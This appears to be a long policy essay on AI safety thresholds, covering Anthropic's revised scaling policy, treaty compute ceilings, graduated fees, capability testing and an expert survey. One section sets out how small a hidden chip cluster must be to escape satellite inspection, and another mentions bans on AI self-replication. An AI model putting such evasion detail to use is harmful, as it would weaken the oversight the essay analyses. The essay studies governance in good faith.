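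Williams and Freund point out that the revision also reversed Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, the company began with demanding safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Now it begins with less demanding safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, but protection against theft by hostile states became a recommendation for the whole industry. In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

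### Why Anthropic gave it up

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) blames a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quoted an executive saying more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

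Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he was wrong to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough to avoid imposing serious risk but late enough for governments to take their warnings seriously. Anthropic instead found a wide grey zone. In May 2025 it turned on stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, despite a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that a company that stopped work in this zone would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

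Karnofsky also thinks the cliff put pressure on Anthropic's judgement of its own models. The next levels would have required security against state-backed thieves. He believed the company could achieve that in time only by pausing, potentially for years, or by doing something equally drastic, so declaring that a model had reached those levels could have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. A tax notch creates a similar motive, but a taxpayer has to change her income to stay below it, while Anthropic only had to reach a different judgement about its models.

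The old policy worked better when the required safeguards were achievable. Making models resistant to "jailbreaks", prompts that get around their safeguards, required many departments with other priorities to cooperate. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have become as good at this without something very like the old policy. But staff disagreed about how much security they had promised. Some thought they had to stop theft by skilled employees with authorized access to the models, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company probably met without some of its new controls.

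In November, Anthropic said it had met a threshold that roughly matched the old policy's higher threshold for AI research. Under the old policy, the company would have had to achieve the required security, pause, invoke the exception or conclude that it had not met the threshold. That conclusion would have been easy to defend, because METR's estimate of the speed-up was too uncertain to settle the question. Anthropic declared the threshold met only after making the consequences mild. This fits Karnofsky's view that companies find it easier to be honest about risk when an honest answer does not force them to stop. But this is only one case, and AI had also improved a lot in the meantime.

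Anthropic could also have relieved the pressure by letting an outside body decide whether it had crossed the line. The company says third parties should ideally judge developers' safety arguments. But Williams and Freund note that, for now, Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and that its policy requires independent review only under narrow conditions.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

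Karnofsky presents the revision as correcting a flawed design. Anthropic had always kept the right to change its policy, but he concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself not to, and he says Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

Critics care most about the impression Anthropic gave. They say people trusted and supported the company partly because they believed it would stop, and that Anthropic benefited from this belief and did little to correct it. Many of these critics still think announcing the change early was better than abandoning the promise as soon as keeping it began to hurt the company.

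The sharpest disagreement is over how people should react when a company loosens its policy. Karnofsky objects to treating every such change as dishonourable, because companies will then be afraid to admit mistakes. He wants people to judge each change on its merits. The critics reply that the prospect of public anger was the only thing enforcing the promise. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, similarly expects that if states that sign an agreement cannot shut down one another's AI projects, they will comply mainly to protect their reputations.

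Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. They argue that if Anthropic had kept its promise and paused, which they thought unlikely, it would have fallen behind. If it had instead used the exception, it would have had a reason to claim that its models added little to the overall risk, even when they added a lot. But they say the revision gives up a credible signal of danger, because a report that the risk is unacceptable but the release is justified would not get the same reaction as a pause. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

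Anthropic's defence is stronger on the policy's wording than on its effect. Anyone could read the exception in the policy, but a precommitment works only if other people believe it, and Anthropic benefited from that belief for over two years. A promise that a company can change on its own is closer to a forecast of its behaviour. Readers would be wise to treat the new policy's promises as forecasts too, including the promise to adopt stronger safeguards if competitors do.

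### A delay that no line required

Nine months after dropping the pause promise, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He announced the delay at the end of November in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the key passage. Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

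The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay will have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median effect of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Lifland estimates that this rule, applied throughout takeoff, would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used a model from Lifland's group and found that the 14-day rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers lose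 little by waiting because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost laughably inadequate. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop rather than slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

A stricter numeric limit could do more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies spend at most 15% of their computing power on making AI more capable, with independent auditors checking the figures. They roughly estimate that starting this cap in January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year.

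The November delay is some evidence that a company can restrain itself without a red line. But outsiders could not have demanded it, and they cannot tell what standard Anthropic must reach before it resumes. A competitor deciding whether to slow down too would have little to rely on, because Anthropic could have started the run early without breaking any promise.

Flexible judgement also faces the pressure that Karnofsky described. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a system in which a company may deploy a model only after persuading outside auditors that it is safe. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on contestable judgements under intense pressure to continue. He expects them to approve dangerous models.

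### Treaty ceilings a thousandfold apart

Several groups want governments to set the red line instead, usually as a limit on training compute. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer compute limits to tests of dangerous capabilities, partly because tests can miss unknown ways for a model to fail.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the treaty's limits with those of Al Ramiah and colleagues and of two other proposals, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues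 and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Licensing or monitoring starts | Ban starts |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | 10^25 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |

The 10^25 figure is the least certain of these bans. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as an "initial ceiling" in regulatory proposals, and say that crossing it would trigger more scrutiny.

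The spread partly reflects different aims. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI from becoming any more capable while letting people keep using existing models. Their ceiling is below the compute used to train models near the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The ceilings of 10^27 FLOP allowed larger models than most that existed at the time, subject to a licence. That room has shrunk. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP in April 2025 would be equivalent to one of about 10^27 FLOP now.

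The two proposals with the same ceiling also limit the speed of computing clusters, but at different levels. *A Narrow Path* sets the maximum at 10^19 operations a second and *Keep the Future Human* at 10^20. Running nonstop at full speed, the slower cluster would need just over three years to reach 10^27 operations, while the faster one would need less than four months.

Different margins of safety could explain the rest. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and that they set their limit low because one that was too high could be disastrous. Suppose two negotiators agree that the danger probably begins around 10^27 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten (a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one power of ten).

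| Ceiling | Chance that danger begins below it |
|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 50% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.3% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.13% |

Two negotiators with the same views about AI could choose ceilings a thousandfold apart because they accept different levels of risk. One who would accept a 50% chance of setting the ceiling too high would choose 10^27, and one who would accept only about a 1 in 700 chance would choose 10^24.

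The choice of number is still somewhat arbitrary, since every group chose a power of ten and none shows that 10^24 is better than 2 × 10^24, but this is harmless. The bigger problem for Schelling's argument is that several powers of ten are conspicuous, and negotiators with different aims will favour different ones. The EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26 may have an advantage because governments and companies already use them. "No run larger than the largest so far" might be an even more natural limit, but developers often keep the size of that run secret.

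### Keeping the line in place

A treaty ceiling can become less effective even if everyone obeys it, for the same reason the EU's fixed threshold does: better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then in a little over six years a developer could do with 10^24 FLOP what takes 10^27 today. Progress also comes in bursts. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban some research on AI algorithms as well, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

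Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead have experts revise the limit regularly, lowering it when a model reached the same test results with less compute. Each revision would reopen the argument about where to draw the line, which a focal point is supposed to settle. Signatories could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on how test results would change the limit.

They would also need to decide when to raise it. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval arms and the environment, and found none that specified what conditions would end the whole agreement. He notes a tension between making conditions easy to verify and making them track risk accurately. A fixed expiry date is clear, but developers could use the time before it to prepare to race. A condition that AI has become safe enough would address the main concern directly, but companies with money at stake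 would try to meet any official test of it. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions.

He also suggests that a country should give four months' notice before withdrawing. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so the signatories could respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. This sharp cutoff therefore has a reason behind it, although the reason would weaken if construction became faster.

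### Could anyone see a breach?

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a secret data centre must be for inspectors to miss it. Satellites can usually find sites with the equivalent of at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draw about 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment, unless the owner deliberately hides them. One automated classifier found every site in its sample above that power level and missed all four below it. A site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. If the owner is trying to hide it, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

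The following table shows how long hidden chips would take to reach each ceiling at 40% of their peak speed.

| Hidden H100 chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A low ceiling leaves more room for error about where danger begins, but it is much easier to break in secret. To make secret violations harder, Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Satellites cannot find such small groups, so governments would have to trace the chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace most of the rest, but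 around a million might remain unaccounted for.

New chips are easier to track because so few factories can make them. The problem of hidden chips should therefore shrink as old chips wear out, unless better algorithms make small clusters dangerous first.

### Lines on conduct

Other campaigners want to forbid kinds of conduct instead. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree on enforceable international red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers' suggested bans included giving AI control over nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and letting it copy itself without human authorisation.

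Some of these lines are as simple as "no gas", which helps countries agree on them but doesn't make breaches easier to detect. A government either lets an AI system order a nuclear launch or it doesn't, so diplomats don't have to choose a numeric threshold. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though their governments agreed on little else about AI. But they did not set up any way to check, and outsiders cannot easily inspect a nuclear command system.

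Other prohibitions on conduct implicitly depend on a number. A ban on AI that copies itself without permission is clearly violated once a model has done so, but by then it may be too late to act. A regulator who wants to act earlier has to decide how close a model may come to having that ability. Anthropic's first policy set the threshold at completing half of a short list of tasks, which reintroduced all the problems of noise and test design. Similarly, a ban on "mass surveillance" requires a decision about how many people must be watched before it applies. A prohibition on conduct best avoids the numeric cliff when it forbids a decision that people make, such as connecting an AI system to a weapon, instead of an ability that develops gradually.

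### When the cliff is worth its cost

Anthropic's promise to pause was unlikely to hold. The company judged for itself whether it had crossed the line, its rivals had made no promise that could hold them back at the same time, and the safeguards it needed to resume might have taken years. A precise number would not have saved the promise, because the threshold for AI research already included one.

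A treaty ceiling on compute is more promising because it would bind competitors at the same time and give inspectors something physical to look for. Until governments account for most of the world's chips, inspectors could enforce a ceiling near 10^27 FLOP far more confidently than one of 10^24. A ceiling that high makes sense only if the signatories think the danger begins well above it. If they fear it begins lower, they should trace chips before relying on a lower ceiling.

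The cliff also does less harm under some rules than others. A compute ceiling would deny people a model just above the line that might have been harmless and useful, and a lower ceiling would mean a greater loss. But almost nobody loses anything valuable when a government stops just short of letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

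## Can duties rise gradually instead?

Many duties in AI law can be made lighter or heavier, unlike a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. A developer can test a model for a day or for three months, and report to a regulator once a year or once a week. Legislators could make these duties grow with the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request, concedes that most risks vary continuously while thresholds sort developers into separate groups. It still treats thresholds as a standard tool, and mostly discusses how to choose better ones.

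### A fee that rises with compute

Suppose a law's duties cost a developer $10 million as soon as its model passes 10^25 FLOP. If a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, one of 10^25 costs about $14 million, so the duties would add about 70% to the cost of a run just over the threshold. A developer planning a run of 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP could save the whole $10 million by stopping at 9.9 × 10^24, which takes about 2% less compute.

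Suppose the government instead charges a fee that starts from zero at 10^24 FLOP and rises by $10 million with each tenfold increase in training compute. In millions of dollars, the fee is 10 × log10(C / 10^24), where C is the training compute in FLOP. Going from 9.9 × 10^24 to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP raises the fee by 10 × log10(1.01/0.99) million dollars, or about $87,000.

The government could also charge the fee in steps, adding $1 million each time compute grows by about 26%, which makes ten steps per tenfold increase.

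| Training compute | Single cutoff | Steps of $1 million | Continuous fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 5 × 10^24 | $0 | $6 million | $7.0 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | $0 | $9 million | $9.96 million |
| 1.01 × 10^25 | $10 million | $10 million | $10.04 million |
| 2 × 10^25 | $10 million | $13 million | $13.0 million |
| 10^26 | $10 million | $20 million | $20.0 million |

The continuous fee removes the cliff, but a developer at 5 × 10^24 FLOP now pays $7 million instead of nothing. The government could spare that developer by starting the fee at 10^25, but the developer of a model at 2 × 10^25 would then pay only $3 million. A steeper fee could start at 10^25 and reach the full $10 million at 2 × 10^25. A developer that passed 10^25 by 1% would then pay about $144,000, far less than $10 million.

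A gradual fee also gives developers some reason to use less compute at any model size. At 10^25 FLOP, 1% more compute costs about $140,000 in chip time and $43,000 in fees. At 10^26, the chip time costs $1.4 million and the fee is still $43,000. This schedule therefore discourages growth most among smaller models, which makes little sense if larger ones are more dangerous. A legislator could make the fee rise faster as compute increases, but nobody knows how much faster it should rise.

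The slope is therefore a chosen number, just as the cutoff was, but mistakes in it do less damage. Raising the slope from $10 million to $11 million per tenfold increase raises every fee by 10%. By contrast, moving a cutoff from 1.0 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP changes nothing for most developers but removes the entire duty for the few that fall between the two values.

A single cutoff gives only developers near 10^25 FLOP much reason to argue about whether synthetic data counts toward compute, but a continuous fee would give that reason to every developer above the starting point. Regulators would therefore have to check many more counts. The two standard estimates of compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a developer that could choose the lower figure would save about $1.5 million at any size.

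A smoother schedule also doesn't improve a poor proxy. A developer that used extra inference instead of a hundredfold increase in training compute, as in Ansari's example, could save $20 million under the continuous fee while offering much the same abilities.

### Steps and phase-ins

Steps are easier to read than a formula. They also reduce the reward for staying just below 10^25 FLOP from $10 million to $1 million, although they create many more compute levels at which a developer might want to stop. Legislators have usually chosen only a few steps, as with the EU's two compute thresholds. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, set different requirements for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* suggests lighter burdens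 for less risky models as one way for regulators to handle the growing number of models above any fixed compute threshold.

Duties can also phase in over time. A company whose revenue passes $500 million could have to write a short safety plan in its first year above that line and a full one in its second. Phase-ins suit companies better than models, because leading developers replace their models every few months. A two-year phase-in for a model might end after most people had stopped using it. A delay also makes little sense if the model is dangerous on the day it comes out.

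In AI, whether a duty should rise gradually depends heavily on the duty, partly because readability matters more for some duties than for others. Taxpayers manage with formulas because governments publish tables and calculators, and a compute fee could work the same way. But a regulator who required 8% more testing for a slightly larger model would have trouble proving that a company had done only 5% more. The legal article *Continuity in Morality and Law* (2021) argues that there are reasons for and against making law continuous, and that people often lack the evidence to tell how continuous it should be at a particular time and place.

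### Which duties come in amounts?

| Duty | Can it rise gradually? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Yes | A charge for each increase in compute or spending |
| Insurance | Yes | More cover for models that could do more harm |
| Depth of testing | Mostly | More tasks, more attempts and more of outside testers' time |
| Frequency of reports | In steps | Yearly, then quarterly, then monthly |
| Security | Partly | Spending can rise smoothly, but protection may not |
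| Notification | No | The developer has told the regulator or it hasn't |
| Release | Only partly | A company can start with a few users, but cannot take back published weights |

The duties states have already adopted are fairly easy to scale. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. A state could ask larger developers for more detailed plans or more frequent reports.

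Notification can stay at a sharp cutoff because it takes little effort. Whether security duties should rise gradually is harder to judge. A developer that spends 90% of what it would take to keep out a hostile state's hackers may get much less than 90% of the protection, since the hackers need only one way in. A rule that made security budgets rise smoothly could waste money on defences that still leave a gap. A sudden increase in the security duty may be justified because protection also increases suddenly once the last gap is closed.

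The largest cliffs are likely to remain in decisions about release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An official could attach conditions or approve a limited release first, but eventually has to say yes or no.

### Testing first, then deciding

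Another way to flatten the cliff, proposed by Heim and Koessler, is to use a compute threshold to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which safeguards they need. They argue that the cruder a measure is, the cheaper and less final the duties attached to it should be. Compute should therefore mostly trigger notification and testing. Capability tests cost more but track risk better, so they can justify expensive safeguards.

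Environmental regulators already work this way. Heim and Koessler give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant's concentration has passed a certain level and, if it has, assesses the ecological risk more thoroughly.

Suppose the $10 million duty consists of $1 million for testing and $9 million for safeguards, and one in ten models above 10^25 FLOP turns out to need the safeguards. If only the developers of those models have to pay for safeguards, the average cost of crossing the cutoff falls from $10 million to $1.9 million. A developer that is sure its model is harmless expects to pay only $1 million.

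A developer that expects its model to fail the tests still faces the full $10 million. It therefore has the strongest reason to stay below the compute threshold, and its model is the one the regulator most needs to see. The two-stage design works better if regulators can also include smaller models that look unusually capable, as the European Commission can.

Another advantage of the filter is that it makes testing compulsory. Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, and a co-author point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) that if a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for them. A developer that must run the tests has less room to avoid looking, although it may still test half-heartedly.

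Testing every model would avoid the need for a filter. But Transformer's 2024 opinion piece *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that this would mean thousands of evaluations of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, and that many start-ups could not afford them. It proposes testing each new generation of the largest models and raising the compute threshold if the tests find nothing dangerous.

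A pass mark in the second stage would bring back the problems of noise. Regulators could reduce them by scaling the safeguards with the score, so that a model just above the mark needs only slightly stronger protection than one just below it. Timing is a harder problem, because a developer doesn't know the results until it has trained at least part of the model, and thieves could steal the model before then. This is why Heim and Koessler would let some precautionary security depend on compute.

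### Weighing several criteria together

Thresholds can be based on more than compute and test scores. *The California Report* describes four kinds, based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of building the model, the model's own properties, or its impact on society. It recommends starting with the kind that best fits the law's purpose. For example, legislators can exempt small businesses if they want to protect start-ups, or base the threshold on what a model can do if they fear that criminals will misuse it.

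These quantities become known at different times. Unlike compute, a model's test scores are unknown until after training, and its number of users is unknown until after release, so a rule about how to handle training data cannot depend on the user count. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also considers whether people agree on how to measure a quantity and whether outsiders can check it. It concludes that nobody should use training compute as the only metric, and that regulators need the power to replace a metric as well as update its cutoff.

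The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission weigh several criteria when deciding whether to designate a model as a systemic risk. They include the number of parameters, the amount of data, estimated cost and energy use, test results, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

Combining criteria can create new cliffs if each one has its own cutoff. A law might give a model one point for passing 10^25 FLOP, one for reaching 10,000 business users and one for scoring 50% on a hacking test, with heavy duties beginning at two points. The developer of a model trained on 2 × 10^25 FLOP with 9,999 business users would take on those duties when one more business user registered, whereas under a rule based on compute alone the extra user would make no difference.

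A weighted score could rise smoothly, but somebody would have to choose the weights. In *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, Katz and Sandroni (2021) doubt that this can be done well. They say Kolber's case for smoother law assumes that people can rank the cases in the middle. They borrow an example from Endicott, who compared a thousand people scattered across Hyde Park with six people shouting outside a government building. Both groups are borderline crowds. Adding a seventh person makes the shouting group more of a crowd than it was, but not clearly more of a crowd than the thousand in the park. Without a single order from least to most crowd-like, a judge cannot give a group "60%" of the treatment a crowd would get. Katz and Sandroni think this is why courts usually answer such questions with a yes or no.

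AI models raise the same difficulty. A very capable model with a hundred users and a weaker one with a hundred million are both worrying, for different reasons. A few more users would make the weaker model more worrying than before, but wouldn't show that it is now more worrying than the stronger one.

The argument is less damaging to AI rules than to Kolber's proposals for criminal law. Compute, user numbers and test scores are all stand-ins for the harm a model is likely to do, so in principle they share a common scale, even if experts disagree about where models fall on it. A legislature can also set the weights itself, as tax law does when it combines wages, dividends and deductions into taxable income. Some developers will say that other weights would have ranked their model lower, but if duties rise smoothly with the score, a small change in the weights will change their duties only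 slightly.

### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks, rather than measure their models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

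Applying duties to companies rather than individual models would avoid many counting problems, such as whether a failed training run counts or whether a model that its developer has changed slightly is a new model. A covered company could regularly report any dangerous abilities it had found in its models, and report major decisions in between. The law could also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as a spy among the staff or the theft of a secret training method.

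A $1 billion spending cutoff still creates a cliff, but staying below it saves a company a smaller share of its budget. A $10 million duty is about 1% of $1 billion, compared with 70% of the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run. Using spending also makes it easy to raise duties gradually. A fee of 1% on AI research spending above $1 billion would be $100,000 for a company that spent $1.01 billion and $10 million for one that spent $2 billion.

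Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the cutoff. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies develop frontier AI that this would be easy to spot. They take more seriously the objection that their rule would miss smaller developers. If many companies could build models that help people make biological weapons, regulating the biggest spenders would not be enough, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for that case.

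*The California Report* raises concerns about rules based on general features of a company. A head-count test could miss Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which may look small, and cover a large company in another industry that is only trying AI out. A test based on AI spending mostly avoids these mistakes. It would still miss a developer that built a dangerous model cheaply, and the report cites DeepSeek to show that small companies can build influential and potentially risky models.

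### Speed limits on development

A company can also limit how fast it improves its AI. The research group Forethought suggested this in a rough research note, *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025). Each company would work out how fast it could advance its AI's overall capabilities while keeping its existing safety procedures effective, and promise not to go faster. Faster progress leaves less time for companies to test models, consult outside overseers and discover unexpected risks, and for whistleblowers to speak up. A public limit could also reassure competitors that no company was about to leap ahead recklessly.

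A speed limit is usefully gradual because the further a company is over it, the more the company must slow down. Suppose Anthropic had set a limit of 1.5 times its former pace. It would have had to slow down by 24% at a measured pace of 1.97 times and by 25% at twice the former pace, so the difference would hardly have mattered. Measurement error would still matter, since METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would mean anything from no slowdown to halving the pace.

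Forethought also uses sharp triggers. It regards AI that triples the pace of progress in software (such as training methods) as very dangerous, and treats a doubling as an early warning. A company that sees a doubling should pause unless it has strong protections in place, including security against hostile states. The duty to pause does not rise gradually, but the evidence required is partly on a sliding scale. The company would normally look for three years' worth of progress within 18 months, because a shorter burst could be luck. If AI is very likely the cause, one year's progress in six months would be enough.

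Forethought gives speed limits a somewhat lower priority than security, alignment and outside oversight. Under its proposal, companies could exceed the limit if keeping to it would put them behind a clearly less cautious competitor, and they could adopt a new policy with a higher limit. These exceptions resemble the ones that weakened Anthropic's promise to pause. A law could be firmer than a company's own policy. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress that would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

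### What experts thought of thresholds

The broadest evidence on expert opinion comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by researchers at Oxford, the OECD and GovAI. They invited 379 experts. Most belonged to an OECD network of AI policy experts, and the rest were AI researchers. In September and October 2024, 166 took part, and 116 of them finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

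| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Compute thresholds should not be used alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| There should be several tiers of capability thresholds | 0.90 |
| Compute thresholds should identify models for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Capability thresholds should help decide whether to pause development | 0.50 |
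| Some thresholds should be based on training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be at least two tiers of compute thresholds | 0.24 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The experts mostly supported the idea behind the two-stage filter, but they disagreed about some important parts. They disagreed most about whether any thresholds should be based on compute, and almost as much about whether capability thresholds should help decide when to pause. Private-sector participants were, on average, slightly against using compute to select models for scrutiny (−0.17, compared with 0.79 for everyone else). This gap is uncertain because at most about 25 private-sector participants completed the survey.

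The experts were also unsure how many steps there should be. They rejected a single compute threshold but had no strong view on having at least two, and 14% answered "I don't know" to that question. About a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be expressed in numbers. The survey did not ask about continuous schedules, so it does not show whether experts would prefer a gradual fee to a few steps.

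Schuett and colleagues caution that they did not directly ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and that their questions may have implied that thresholds were. The answers are also old, since the survey began in the same month that OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Many participants had probably given little thought to how inference would affect compute thresholds.

Participants did clearly support one form of gradual duty. They agreed, with an average of 0.90, that there should be a middle range between risks so low that developers need no further safeguards and risks that nobody should accept. Within that range, a developer would keep adding safeguards until the cost of another one was grossly out of proportion to its benefit. Safety regulators in other industries already use this principle, which lets the required effort vary from case to case between two fixed limits.

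## Can a commitment be triggered by a probability?

Even if most duties rose gradually, a company would still have to either release each model or hold it back. If it holds models back when the danger seems high and releases them when it seems low, it has a cutoff, even if it never writes one down. Comparing the downsides of releasing a model and holding it back shows where the cutoff should be.

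### Where to switch

Suppose some safeguards cost C, and without them a disaster that costs L will happen with probability p. If the safeguards would prevent the disaster, a developer that adds them pays C. Without them, the average loss is pL. The safeguards are worth adding when pL is greater than C, or in other words when

p > C/L

If the safeguards cost $50 million and the disaster would cost $5 billion, the developer should switch at a probability of 1%.

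| Probability of disaster | Cost with safeguards | Average cost without them | Average cost of choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 million | $5 million | $45 million |
| 0.9% | $50 million | $45 million | $5 million |
| 1% | $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| 1.1% | $50 million | $55 million | $5 million |
| 5% | $50 million | $250 million | $200 million |

The decision flips at 1%, but the average cost of the better choice rises steadily to $50 million at that point and then stays there. The cutoff is therefore a kink in the cost, not a jump. A developer that estimates 0.9% when the true probability is 1.1% will wrongly skip the safeguards, but the mistake costs only $5 million on average.

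People can also argue about this cutoff more productively than about a bare number, because it follows from stated costs. If the safeguards would prevent only half of such disasters, the cutoff rises to 2%. If the disaster would cost $50 billion, the cutoff falls to 0.1%. Someone who thinks a disaster is worse than its average cost suggests, perhaps because it is irreversible, can use a larger L.

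Different actions have different cutoffs. A $1 million monitoring system that would prevent half of these disasters is worth buying at a probability of 0.04%, while a $1 billion delay that would prevent all of them is worthwhile only above 20%. A company could therefore use one probability estimate to trigger several steps, as long as it re-estimates the risk after each step.

The cutoff also depends on how much of the loss the company would have to pay. If it would pay only $500 million of the $5 billion, safeguards would save it money only at probabilities above 10%. At 5%, it would save money by skipping safeguards that are worth $200 million more to society than they cost.

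### Guard bands

Developers often have a test score instead of a probability, and the score contains sampling error. One way to deal with this is a guard band, a safety margin used in metrology, the science of measurement. Suppose a bolt must be no wider than 10 millimetres and an inspector's gauge has a standard error of 0.02 millimetres. If an oversized bolt would be dangerous, the inspector can reject every bolt that measures more than 9.97 millimetres, which leaves a guard band of 0.03 millimetres.

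A developer can do the same with a 50% pass mark on a 40-task test. For a model whose true success rate is 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or about 8 percentage points. Such a model will score more than 1.645 standard errors below its true rate about 1 time in 20, so the developer should act at about 37%, or 15 of the 40 tasks. The developer would then miss such a model 4% of the time, compared with 44% if it waited for 20 tasks.

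The drawback of triggering a commitment by a probability is false alarms. The table gives the chance that a developer acts under each of three rules. The third rule uses a 400-task test, for which the guard band is only 4 points wide.

| True success rate | Act at 20 of 40 | Act at 15 of 40 | Act at 184 of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Under 1% | 19% | Under 0.01% |
| 40% | 13% | 68% | Under 1% |
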